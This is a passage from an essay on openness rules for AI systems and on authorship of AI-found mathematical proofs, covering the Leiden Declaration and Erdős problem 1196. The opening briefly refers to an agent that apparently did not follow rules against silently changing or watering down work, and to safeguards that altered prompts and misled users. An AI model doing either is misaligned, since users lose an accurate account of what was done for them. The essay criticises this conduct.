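Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules both call for that kind of openness. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says Claude should not do something other than what the user requested unless asked to. Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it must make clear that it is declining. Delivering a watered-down result while presenting it as complete counts as a form of dishonesty. If Claude notices a second bug while fixing the first, it should point it out but need not fix it. OpenAI's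 Model Spec similarly tells models editing text or code not to change anything the user didn't ask them to change.

These rules would have been enough for Kozloski if the agent had followed them. They don't obviously cover the June safeguards, which worked partly by changing the prompt before the model received it. Claude could have answered the altered prompt honestly while the system as a whole misled the user. A rule against silent substitution therefore has to apply to the company that runs the model as well as to the model.

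### Who signs a proof

Mathematicians argued for much of 2026 about whose name belongs on a proof an AI found. The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI use rose from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August, and 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution (Abrishami, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). By late November, about half of new papers disclosed some AI contribution (Quanta Magazine, *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*).

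The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June with the International Mathematical Union's endorsement, starts from the principle that specific authors take credit for discovering a result and responsibility for its correctness. According to The Next Web, it advises mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, remain responsible for their results and not credit AI systems as authors. Its *Signatories* list has 4,440 names.

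The people credited with a discovery used to be the ones responsible for its correctness. That credit and responsibility were split in the case of problem 1196 on a list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Liam Price, who according to Nature has no formal training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved it with a strategy that surprised specialists. Experts then checked the proof. Dahlgren, in *The Leiden Declaration*, asks who the author is. Price chose the problem and the model found the argument, but only the experts could vouch for it.

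Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* reports that several mathematicians declined to sign the declaration because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof can sometimes deserve authorship. It defends human-only authorship as a political position that doesn't follow from the concept of an author. Most academic publishers exclude AI from authorship on the practical ground that a tool can't take responsibility for a paper.

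That reason doesn't exclude a company from being an author. OpenAI's paper on another Erdős problem, about distances between points, lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) recounts that when a blogger named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result. Anthropic has instead listed Claude as an author, according to Quanta. Readers who see Claude's name know where the argument came from but have nobody to ask about a gap in it. OpenAI can publish a correction, but listing only the company hides who, if anyone, understood the proof.

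*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations that drew on more than 600 survey replies from mathematicians, is mainly concerned with understanding. It describes a norm that authors understand their paper's argument, have checked it themselves, take full responsibility for it, give talks and answer colleagues' questions. The survey followed OpenAI's announcement of many results without details. Howlett reports in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that some experts accused the company of research misconduct in August, after it released ten AI-generated results over a weekend.

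Computer-checked proofs weaken one part of this norm. If a proof-checking program has verified every step and the formal statement matches the paper's claim, readers no longer have to take an author's word that the argument is correct. They still need somebody to credit earlier work and explain why the result is true. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford thinks the aim should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether humans, AI or both make the discoveries, which implies that a clear explanation matters more than whose name is on it.

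Huiberts thinks people who write papers with AI have often worked partly as "machine operators", and she wants a full section on how they used the model. In her view, a note that a model proved three of the lemmas only assigns credit. Mathematicians could combine her proposal with two lines like the Linux kernel's, one naming the people who take responsibility for the paper and the other naming the system that produced the argument. Price's contribution would still be hard to place, since choosing a problem and asking a machine to solve it is neither taking responsibility for the paper nor producing the argument.
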